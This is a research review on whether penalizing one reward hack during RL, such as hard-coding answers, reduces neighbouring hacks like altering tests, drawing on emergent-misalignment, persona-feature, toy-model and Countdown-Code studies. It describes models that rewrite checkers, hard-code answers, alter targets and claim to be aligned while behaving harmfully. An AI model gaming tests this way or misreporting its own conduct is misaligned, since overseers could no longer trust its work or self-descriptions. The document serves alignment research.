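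Marks and colleagues don't claim that the assistant's character explains everything a model does. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It might learn to choose whichever persona a given user finds engaging, so that the system as a whole pursues engagement even if no persona has that goal. Training that changes the assistant's character might never affect this proxy goal, because it would lie outside any character. They expect much more fine-tuning to give such mechanisms more opportunity to form, but report that their account did not become noticeably less useful for understanding models during 2025, when fine-tuning grew substantially.

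### Features inside the model

If a change of persona causes the broad misbehavior, it should be detectable inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to something recognizable, such as sarcasm. Researchers call these directions features and use two operations to test whether a feature affects behavior.

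Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

*h′ = h + αv*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the other way. Projection removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction:

*h′ = h − (h·v)v*,

where *v* has length 1 and *h·v* measures how far *h* extends along it. If *v* pointed straight up, steering would raise or lower the point and projection would press it flat against the floor. All points that differ only in height end up in the same place, so the layers that follow can't tell them apart.

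Wang and colleagues steered versions of GPT-4o trained on bad advice and insecure code. They found candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They took the thousand features whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions, steered with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

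The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Many of the other features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The autoencoder was built from the pretrained version of GPT-4o, so the toxic persona existed before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice.

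When Wang and colleagues used RL to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of these models referred to having a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

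Another of their results matters more for penalties on reward hacks. The model that had learned to hack real coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active. The feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of a dataset was harmful, well below the share at which misaligned answers appeared. Reward hacking may partly involve the same feature as overt misalignment, even in a model that seems aligned on other questions.

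Different features produce different kinds of bad behavior, though. Steering with the toxic persona produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes other features that became less active after training on bad advice. The one that fell most is normally active at the start of every assistant reply and seems to represent the default, helpful character. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Turning down features of this kind in the original model had only a limited effect, so losing the helpful character doesn't seem to be enough to produce a malicious one. A correction could therefore work by weakening a bad persona or by strengthening the good one, and the two might not generalize equally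 widely.

#### Removing a persona before it forms

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after harmful training, whereas Nadaf fixed the directions in advance. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Repeating this for many responses gave a subspace (a small set of directions) for each of four subjects. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and the subspace for code fitted the common pattern almost as well as the others.

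Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while projecting the shared directions out of its activations at every step. The model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after normal training on the same data, and 0% of the time after training with the projection. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference (27.5%). Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised misalignment steadily as they were added more strongly, up to 45.4%. Adding a random direction of equal strength had no such effect.

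This is the most direct evidence that the broad misbehavior depends on something shared that was present before fine-tuning. However, the projection also eliminated the bad advice on the subject of the training data, which is a failure for anyone who wants to keep a narrow skill without the side effects. For the question of penalties, the result is suggestive, because we would expect it if reckless advice on one subject were itself an expression of general recklessness. Nadaf considers that interpretation plausible but can't rule out that the projection simply destroyed the model's ability to represent a bad character. The measure of the narrow behavior also isn't independent, because it comes from the same alignment scores as the main result. All of this evidence is from one model of modest size.

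Timing mattered a great deal. When Nadaf applied the projection only after training, as the model generated its answers, it removed about a third of the misalignment. Attempts to edit the disposition out of the finished model's parameters failed. After one such edit, the persona directions re-formed almost entirely in the space it had cleared.

Other measurements are compatible with the accumulation account. A single training step on ordinary, harmless chat also shifted the model's preferences toward misaligned answers, slightly more than a step on insecure code did. The effect that depended on bad intent was small compared with this general shift. Nadaf also divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects, on the theory that bad advice about many subjects is stronger evidence about a character than bad advice about one. Training on the mixture shifted the model's preferences more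 than simply merging the changes from four separate training runs, but another version of the measure reversed the result. Of the model's answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four subjects and 15.4% on average after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Developers could penalize the persona features directly instead of waiting for bad behavior, but the three published attempts Nadaf cites are not encouraging. One group penalized misalignment features, but the misalignment returned on a second pass through the data. A penalty on the direction for a character trait failed because training shifted to other directions that could represent the same trait. A third group steered a model away from the persona direction during training, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. The first two results look like examples of the nearest unblocked strategy inside the network.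 But the training data in these experiments still rewarded bad advice, which pushed training toward other ways of producing it. A penalty on the bad behavior itself would at least remove that pressure for the behavior it covers.

#### Where the features come from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features back to the kind of text that might have produced them. They first repeated the steering experiments on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to attempts to push an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Features picked at random from the same pool almost never had any effect. Subtracting the right feature from a misaligned model reduced its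 rate of misaligned answers to about 1%, but some of the features best at causing misalignment were poor at removing it.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most, using them as a stand-in because the models' pretraining data is not public. The search turned up recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. Persona selection offers a natural explanation, since a harmful reply from the assistant is evidence about the assistant's own character, whereas a story about a villain is evidence about someone else. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written phrasing.

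In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer website. Downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so human-written text can cause it too. Upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, though less. A good chemistry answer doesn't obviously suggest a bad character, so this smaller effect is better explained by a gradual loss of earlier safety training, which can happen whenever a model trains further on something new.

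### The easier lesson

Training on bad medical advice could teach a model at least two behaviors, giving bad advice only about medicine or giving bad advice on any subject. Both fit every training example, so which one the model learns depends on which is easier for training to reach.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by its efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the model fits the training data well, and stable if small disturbances to the model don't spoil that fit.

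The broader lesson is plausibly the simpler one. To learn the narrow lesson, the model has to be reckless about medicine but sensible about everything else, so it must learn where medicine ends. If pretraining has already given the model a representation of a reckless speaker, the broader lesson only requires strengthening that representation. Marks and colleagues make a similar argument for personas in general. They compare training to evolution, which adapted the same bones into the forelimbs of many different vertebrates rather than producing a new limb from scratch each time.

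Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution that ordinary training might have missed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times with different learning-rate schedules, which set how the size of each adjustment changes during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered that size, which might move the model from one solution to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both learned the financial data better and stayed better aligned on other questions. A large gap within such a pair would have suggested a narrower solution, but the gaps were small and shrank as the number of test questions grew, as we'd expect if they were mostly noise.

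The search covered one model, one dataset and one way of varying the training, so it shows only that a narrow solution is hard to find by accident. Narrower solutions probably exist, since stopping early and training only the last layers each reduced the spread in some models. But both methods restrict training, and neither found a narrow solution that unrestricted training on harmful data tends to settle on.

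On this account, a penalty on hard-coding will reduce other kinds of cheating too if "stop cheating" is easier for the model to learn than "stop hard-coding". The experiments don't show which is easier for a model that already cheats. Such a model may well have a representation of honest work from pretraining, which would favor the general change. But hard-coded solutions have a recognizable form, and learning to avoid that form might be easier still.

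Zhang and colleagues also found signs that spread depends on similarity. Fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in similar directions on prompts from the training data and prompts from unrelated tests, and the shifts were more alike where the two sets of prompts had overlapped more beforehand. The activations for a test question before harmful training accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answer was afterwards. A general change of character would not by itself explain why alignment drops so much more on some questions than on others. If spread does depend on similarity, a penalty should help most in situations that the model represents much like the penalized one. Hard-coding and test tampering would be good candidates, because both come up when a model faces a programming task that it can't easily solve.

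### Does the model become one character?

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's traits often didn't change together, although the word "persona" suggests they would. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets, then showed each resulting model two descriptions of AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

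Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned description of themselves at least 96% of the time, which matched their behavior. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the aligned description every time. Yet when each model answered 350 questions ten times, the legal-advice model gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of them and the security-advice model to 97%. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give, it chose its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

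These models may still have a consistent persona. Someone who gives harmful legal advice and claims to be trustworthy is a familiar type, and arguably a more believable character than a villain who admits to it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without much affecting the traits behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for these two sets of traits were nearly at right angles inside every model, so either could change without the other. A penalty might also improve how a model describes itself while leaving much of its behavior unchanged, in which case asking the model whether it still cheats would be a poor test.

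*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* goes further and proposes that harmful training damages a model's ability to maintain a persona at all. The evidence comes from models answering a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19% before training. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. They did no detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

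An unmodified model told to play a toxic character gave low ratings to care and fairness. The insecure-code models, which weren't given a character to play, mostly gave high ratings to every moral value, including those two. Their ratings don't fit a villainous character, or at least not one that is open about its values.

It is unclear how much of the broad misbehavior this breakdown explains. Training on secure code caused much of the same change. GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings rose to 48%, and its consistency fell by 60% on average, compared with 75% after insecure code. In Qwen3-235B, activations for different characters varied in fewer ways after insecure-code training, but mainly in the last layers, and each version of the model came from a single training run. The proposal also allows the assistant's character to get worse at the same time as the model's ability to keep characters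 apart declines. To the extent that the misbehavior results from this breakdown, penalizing one part of it would not necessarily fix the rest.

These effects may not be robust enough to need a deep explanation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. The realigned models at first seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, but the resistance disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers in the training data. The paper concludes that superficial properties of the data can cause much of what looks like a change in the model, and that evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment is limited. Nadaf replies that the length difference was in the data created for realignment, not in the original harmful datasets, so it casts doubt on the apparent resistance but not on the misalignment. That seems right, but anyone measuring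 how far a correction spreads should still check that the corrected behavior doesn't differ from the original in some trivial way that the model could learn instead.

### What a penalty would have to reach

Under all three explanations, a penalty on one behavior spreads to related behaviors only if they share an underlying disposition. If persona selection explains the spread, the characters who hard-code answers must also be the ones who alter tests. If internal features explain it, some of the same features must drive both behaviors. If ease of learning explains it, weakening the shared disposition must be easier than suppressing only the penalized behavior.

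Two behaviors can look similar without sharing a cause, so their similarity doesn't settle whether penalizing one will reduce the other. One coding model might hard-code answers because it has learned to make tests pass by any available means, and it might alter tests for the same reason. Another might hard-code answers because it habitually imitates the examples in front of it, and alter a test only when the test looks mistaken. Penalizing hard-coding could make test tampering rarer in the first model but would probably not affect it in the second.

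Wang and colleagues' reward-hacking model had a more active toxic persona and was more deceptive, which suggests that its hacks had something in common with other misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein's models, whose training was stopped early, wrote insecure code but behaved normally elsewhere, so the same kind of bad behavior can also occur without much of a shared disposition. A grader that scores only the bad code would give both models the same penalty.

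## Does the same reasoning apply to penalties?

The argument that penalties should spread has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on a narrow behavior changes a model's broad dispositions.
2. Penalizing a behavior is a form of narrow training.
3. So a penalty also changes broad dispositions, and neighboring loopholes become less likely.

The evidence so far supports the claim that narrow training generalizes broadly fairly well for OpenAI's larger models and for training on bad advice, and less well for small open models and for training on insecure code. Corrections may not spread as far as bad behavior does. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that when AI agents searched for ways to fix alignment failures in small open models, the agents that optimized against only one benchmark didn't find fixes that generalized.

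The premises also don't guarantee the conclusion, because a penalty has to change the disposition in the right direction and by enough to outweigh the other effects of training. Suppose a penalty on hard-coding makes a model slightly less inclined to cheat in general, but the same training run keeps rewarding it for altering tests. Both premises would be true, but the model could still alter tests more often than before.

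The argument for applying the same reasoning to penalties is weakest where it assumes that a penalty is the same kind of training as the experiments used, because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning give a model quite different information.

### Demonstrations and penalties

In SFT, each example raises the probability of the response it contains and lowers the probability of every alternative. The 6,000 examples of insecure code therefore pushed GPT-4o toward insecure code, regardless of what it would have written on its own.

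In RL, the model generates the responses. A low score makes a response less likely, but it doesn't specify a better one. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100%, so any probability the penalized response loses goes to other responses.

Where it goes depends on which other responses the model produces and how they score. A popular algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a coding model attempts a problem eight times. Four attempts hard-code the answers, two alter the tests, one is an honest solution that passes, and one is an honest solution that fails. If the grader gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.875, and each altered test scores 0.125 above it. If the developers then penalize hard-coding by giving those four attempts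 −1, the average drops to −0.125. Each altered test is now 1.125 above average, as is the honest solution that passed, while the honest solution that failed is 0.125 above. The penalty on hard-coding thus makes the training signal in favor of altering tests nine times as strong, before any rescaling, even though the reward for altering tests hasn't changed.

Responses that the model never tries get no score. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about both motivations and actions, since the reward function evaluates only those that the model explores. If a loophole doesn't come up in training, exploiting it can't be reinforced directly, so any change in the model's tendency to exploit it has to come from generalization. This is the best case for the optimist, but developers can't easily check it during training.

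#### Rewarding actions or motivations

Penalties have a reason to spread only if a score affects more than the response that received it. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarizes a framework in which it does. A model has several motivations it might act on in a task, and each leads to some behavior. When a behavior earns a high reward, the model gets better at it, and the motivation behind it grows stronger at the expense of the others. Both changes carry over to other tasks to the extent that those tasks are similar.

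A "motivation" here can be as simple as "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket", an example from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which develops a related account. In this model, training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behavior that causes the pattern to be selected. How likely the pattern was to begin with also matters, much as a prior does in Bayes' rule.

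These accounts imply that even if the goal "make the tests pass" produced the coding model's hard-coding, training still rewards that goal when it produces anything else. If the goal leads to hard-coding in half of the attempts and to altered tests in the other half, training penalizes it as often as it rewards it. The effect on the goal depends on the balance between the penalties and the rewards.

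People who explain generalization through personas sometimes treat this difference from SFT as minor. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a view that RL is basically SFT with a reward in place of demonstrations, so a penalty amounts to telling the model to be less like one character. It objects that enough RL can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read and less faithful to how the model reached its answer. If RL only chose among human-like characters, we'd expect the reasoning to stay human-like. A penalty under strong RL could therefore move a model toward a strategy that doesn't belong to any character, and the persona accounts would help little in predicting what else would change. The objection is weaker for light RL, which may well resemble choosing a persona.

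### A toy model with two loopholes

A penalty might reduce the general tendency to cheat and still make one kind of cheating more common. The following calculation shows how, using a hypothetical model that doesn't come from the literature.

A coding model has three options: do honest work, hard-code the answers, or alter the tests. Each option has a number called a logit. An option's probability is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these values for all three options. The number *t*, which starts at 0, represents a shared disposition to cheat, so it appears in the logits for both hard-coding and altering the tests. The grader penalizes hard-coding but doesn't detect altered tests. Honest work has a reward of 0.5 because it passes only half the time.

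| | Honest work | Hard-coding | Altering the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 1 + *t* | 0.5 + *t* |
| Reward | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability before training | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Probability after one step | 21.7% | 33.5% | 44.8% |

Training can change *t*, and it can also change the 1 and the 0.5, which represent the model's specific habits of hard-coding and altering tests. A policy-gradient step, the basic operation of RL for language models, moves each of these numbers in proportion to its gradient, which is how fast the average reward would rise if that number rose. For an option with probability *p* and reward *r*, the gradient of its own term is

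*p × (r − J)*,

where *J* is the average reward over all three options, here −0.106. An option gains if it pays better than average, and it changes faster if the model chooses it often.

For hard-coding, this gives 0.506 × (−1 + 0.106) = −0.453. For altering the tests, it gives 0.307 × (1 + 0.106) = +0.340. Raising *t* raises both logits at once, so its gradient is the sum of the two, −0.113. The penalty does spread, in the sense that the model becomes less inclined to cheat in general. But with a step size of 1, the logit for altering the tests changes by 0.340 − 0.113 = +0.227, while the logit for honest work stays at 0. Altering the tests gains on honest work despite the decline in the shared disposition. (If honest work also had a term that training could change, the gain would shrink to 0.114.)

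Developers who tracked only the total cheating rate would see a small improvement, from 81.4% to 78.3%. They would miss a 17-point drop in hard-coding and a 14-point rise in altered tests.

#### When the loophole is missing from training

If the model cannot alter the tests during training, perhaps because the test files are read-only, it chooses only between honest work and hard-coding. The gradient of *t* is then −0.295, more than twice as large as before. Nothing rewards altering the tests, so the term specific to altering them stays at 0.5.

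If the model later gets a task where the only way to cheat is to alter the tests, it does so 55% of the time, compared with 62% without the penalty. The penalty on hard-coding has also reduced a kind of cheating that it didn't target. When both loopholes are open, however, the penalty raises the rate of altering the tests slightly, from 30.7% to 32.9%. Altering the tests has become less likely relative to honest work, but hard-coding has fallen even more, so the model alters the tests in some cases where it would otherwise have hard-coded. A developer could therefore see a neighboring loophole used more often even when a penalty generalizes in the right direction.

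#### More training

The effect on *t* is less encouraging over many steps. *t* falls as long as cheating, averaged over both loopholes, gets less reward than honest work. This is true at first because most of the cheating is hard-coding. As hard-coding becomes rare, cheating increasingly means altering the tests, which gets twice the reward of honest work. With gradient steps of size 1, *t* falls for three steps and then starts to rise. After eight steps, it is back where it started, and the model alters the tests 88% of the time.

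The good effect on other loopholes was therefore temporary. If training had stopped after three steps, a loophole that never appeared in training would have become less attractive relative to honest work. After eight steps that benefit is gone, and later steps do harm. If honest work always passed, its reward would be 1, so cheating could never earn a higher average reward and *t* would never rise. This gives developers a reason to train on tasks that the model can solve.

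*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to study when training selects a general disposition to reason about how to get reward over behaviors that score well without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more diverse RL makes the general disposition more likely to emerge, and that enough diversity lets it dominate by the end of training even if it is very unlikely at the start. If that is right, a penalty in one kind of task has to compete with the rewards from every other task where the same disposition still scores well. Fixing the grader for one programming environment out of a thousand might not shift the shared disposition much.

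### What decides which effect is larger

In the toy model, the result depends heavily on how often the model already alters tests. Suppose the term for altering tests starts at −3 instead of 0.5, so that the model does it about 1.3% of the time. That term's gradient is only +0.021, because the model seldom alters tests, while the gradient of *t* is −0.285. The first step now makes altering tests less attractive relative to honest work, by 0.265. The behavior would eventually recover, because it still earns more reward than anything else. In a real training run, though, such a rare behavior might not occur often enough to recover.

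Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates the same "rich-get-richer" tendency. The research group studies models just before heavy RL, when pretraining and SFT have already set their habits. Behaviors that are common at that point get more practice and more reinforcement. A penalty is therefore more likely to generalize if developers apply it before the model has found the other loopholes.

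The result also depends on how easily training can change the general disposition compared with the specific habits. The calculation above moved both by the same amount for a given gradient. If *t* moved more than three times as far, the first step would have made altering the tests less attractive compared with honest work, even at its original frequency. The explanations for emergent misalignment are relevant to penalties here because a ready-made representation of honest work might be much easier to adjust than a specific habit. Nobody has measured the ratio for reward hacking well enough to put a realistic number into the toy model.

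Demonstrations avoid much of the problem. If the same coding model imitates one example of honest work, the gradient of *t* is −0.814, and the gradient for altering the tests is −0.307. Every form of cheating becomes less likely, including those the grader can't detect, because a demonstration doesn't depend on what the grader can detect. Imitating an example of hard-coding instead raises *t* by 0.186, which is a small version of emergent misalignment. The sizes of these gradients aren't strictly comparable with those for RL, because imitation and RL maximize different things, but their directions do differ. Evidence that bad behavior generalizes from demonstrations is therefore better evidence about demonstrations of good behavior than about penalties.

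Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose another alternative in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They are concerned that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model hacks that the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from detected hacks but confines what it learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, deleting those parameters could also prevent hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. A natural interpretation is that detected and undetected hacks depend partly on the same thing, and that much of it ended up in the deleted parameters. If so, the shared disposition that the optimist needs does exist in these models, but a penalty may not be the best way to remove it.

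### Measuring the pressures on a trait

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle because they have been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. TSD is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause instead of the symptom. The paper, which has coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also reports tests of TSD across different RL pipelines and models.

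Separating the pressures would be useful for penalties because the overall rate of a behavior shows only their net effect. Suppose the rate of altering tests falls by 5 percentage points after a penalty on hard-coding. The penalty might have generalized a little, with nothing working against it. Or it might have lowered the rate by 20 points while an undetected reward for altering tests raised it by 15. In the second case, fixing the grader would probably help a great deal, and training for longer without fixing it could be dangerous.

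#### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, address a closely related question with an explicit formula. They define a trait as any property that we can score for a given prompt and response, and its level as the average score over everything the model might produce. Let *s* be the score, and let *ω* be the probability of a response after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

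*change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]*.

E stands for the average over the responses the model gave before the step, and Cov for the covariance, which is positive when responses with higher scores tend to become more common. Δ*s* is the change in a given response's score. Whether a program alters its tests doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so for a trait like this Δ*s* is zero and only the covariance remains. The second term matters for traits measured inside the network, because training can change how the network represents them.

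When the scores are fixed, the new level is the average of *ω × s*, and the old level is the average of *s*. Since the average of *ω* is 1, their difference is the covariance of *ω* and *s*. Biologists know the full formula as the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next.

In the toy model, *ω* is 1.16 for honest work, 0.66 for hard-coding and 1.46 for altering the tests. Its covariance with the trait "alters the tests" is +0.141, which corresponds to the 14-point rise in that behavior, while its covariance with "cheats in any way" is −0.030, which corresponds to the small overall improvement. Both figures come from the same training step, so whether a penalty appears to have generalized can depend on which trait the developers score.

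Soubki and colleagues are mainly interested in traits that change although the reward doesn't target them, which they call hitchhikers. In their own toy model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, the reward depended only on the quality of a response. A second trait had no effect on the reward but was correlated with quality. It rose during training when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. If no response showed the trait, its level couldn't change. (Altered tests could still become less likely in the example with read-only files because the model could produce them on later tasks, even though it couldn't during training. A developer would have to measure the trait on those later tasks.)

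They then tested the formula on sycophancy in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt mentioned an answer that someone had suggested. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run, so following them earned reward often in some runs and rarely in others. To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checked how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. Over 100 training steps, the changes predicted by the covariance closely matched the measured ones.

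That match is reassuring about the estimation method, but the equation is true by definition. Using it also requires *ω*, which we can calculate only after the training step. We can use it to show that a penalty on hard-coding made altered tests less common, but not to explain why the two were connected or to predict the effect of a penalty that nobody has tried.

#### Predicting the change in advance

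*Steepest Paths First* (2026) attempts a forecast from the model as it is before RL. Its central equation resembles one that the biologist Russell Lande introduced for traits that evolve together:

*Δz = Gβ*.

Here *Δz* lists the changes in the average of each trait, *β* lists how strongly selection favors each trait directly, and *G* describes how the traits vary together. For altered tests, it expands to

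*Δz(altering) = G(altering, hard-coding) × β(hard-coding) + G(altering, altering) × β(altering)*.

The toy model has the same form. Its two loopholes share one term, *t*, and each has one term of its own, so the two values of *G* are 1 and 2. With the gradients as *β*, altering the tests changes by 1 × (−0.453) + 2 × 0.340 = +0.227, as before. The optimist relies on the first product, in which the penalty on one loophole lowers the other through *t*. The nearest unblocked strategy corresponds to the case where that product is close to zero or the second outweighs it.

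*Steepest Paths First* applies its equation to a simpler trait, the length of a model's responses, and compares the predictions with early training in three settings. Even for length, an update's effect was far from obvious. One component made up about 0.01% of an update's squared size but lengthened responses by more than half as much as another component shortened them. The trend could also reverse when the prompts and the limit on response length changed. If the same holds for cheating, developers would need to estimate the strength of the connection between two loopholes for each training setup, and a penalty that generalized well in one setup might not in another.

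## Does correcting one behavior improve others?

Correcting one behavior often improves others, though usually by much less than it improves the target. Most of the evidence comes from studies that demonstrated or rewarded good behavior, and fewer have directly tested penalties on bad behavior. The clearest test of a penalty used a small model and an arithmetic game.

### A penalty on cheating at arithmetic

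In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where they could tell exactly when a model cheated. In a typical puzzle, the model has to combine 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once, to reach 57. It can edit both the file for its answer and the program that checks the answer. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the checker to accept anything, or change the target to a number it knows how to reach. The model earns reward when the checker passes. The researchers separately test whether the model solved the original puzzle and count a pass without a solution as a hack.

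Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with RL alone, and six of them never learned to hack. They then took a fresh copy of one of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and fine-tuned it before RL on about 15,600 answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those answers were hacks, which o4-mini had come up with unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. The fine-tuned model still hardly ever hacked at the start of RL, but by the end it hacked 96% of the time.

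The model also cheated more on ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, cheats made up 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before RL and 38% after. The model hard-coded answers on these exercises, whereas on Countdown puzzles it rewrote the checker. For example, when it had to write a function that finds a number's largest divisor other than the number itself, it wrote one that always returned 1, because 1 was the right answer in both visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that models generalize a disposition to exploit the reward, rather than one technique.

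They then repeated the RL with a penalty *p* on hacking:

- a pass with a real solution earned 1;
- a pass without one earned 1 − *p*;
- a failure earned 0.

The experiment used penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Hacking on Countdown stayed below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles. Cheating on the programming problems also fell as the penalty grew. With the largest penalty, the rate was 0.15 instead of 0.38 on HumanEval, and 0.03 instead of 0.14 on a harder set of problems from the website LeetCode. The model had not trained on either set, and nobody had penalized hard-coding. A penalty on one way of cheating therefore reduced another, as the optimist would predict.

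But the penalty was there from the start of RL, when the model hardly ever hacked, so it only kept the habit from growing. That may be easier than removing an established habit, and developers often notice a hack only once it is common. Even with the largest penalty, the model cheated on HumanEval five times as often as the original model had.

The penalty also covered every way of cheating in the training environment, since it applied whenever the checker passed without a real solution, so the model had no other loophole to switch to. This matches the favorable case in the previous section's toy model, where the second loophole earns nothing because it is missing from training. If the grader had detected only rewritten checkers, the model could have changed the target number instead. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers, cheated this way.

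It is a little surprising that the penalty worked so well, because even the largest one left a hack earning more reward than an honest failure. Suppose the model attempts a puzzle eight times under a penalty of 0.75, and seven attempts fail while one hacks. The hack earns 0.25, which is above the average of about 0.03, so GRPO still reinforces it. (The usual version of GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards, which would reinforce this hack as strongly as with no penalty.) If four attempts solve the puzzle honestly, three fail and one hacks, the average is 0.53 and the hack falls below it. The penalty therefore discourages hacking mainly on puzzles that the model can sometimes solve.

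Other corrections to the same model had different side effects. Khalifa and colleagues tried adding a mild or a strict instruction not to tamper with the checker. Both suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but the model trained with the strict version stopped solving puzzles altogether. Removing the hacks from o4-mini's answers before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking stayed near zero throughout RL, and the final model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Developers have to find the bad examples before using this method, but only once.

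All the penalty results come from one model, and another language model judged which programs counted as cheating. The judge's agreement with humans was moderate to good, and the drop on HumanEval is too large for a few misjudged programs to explain.

Experiments on other failures are weaker evidence about whether correcting one loophole closes neighboring ones. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small models. The best methods also reduced the targeted failure on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But reducing the same failure in a new setting is easier than reducing a related failure that wasn't targeted.

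### Training a model to have less of a trait

In a much broader experiment, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 behavioral traits, including sycophancy, spitefulness, power-seeking and caring about animals. The researchers strengthened one trait at a time in three open models and measured the other 23. They did this in four ways: with an instruction, with eight examples in the prompt, with SFT on 50 demonstrations, and with RL that rewarded the trait. For seven of the traits, they also used SFT to train each model toward less of the trait, and compared this with training toward more of it.

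A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to a scale that stretches the ends, much as the probit does, and divided by the typical spread between answers. The effect of training on trait A on trait B is then

*S(A→B) = level of B after training on A − level of B before*.

In the median run, the other traits moved 0.27 times as far as the targeted trait. If training lowered spitefulness by 2 units, we'd expect a typical other trait to move by about half a unit. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 in every subgroup the researchers checked, including the runs that trained toward less of a trait. By this measure, reducing a trait affects other traits about as much as increasing it does. This is some of the best evidence that broad effects aren't limited to teaching models something new and bad.

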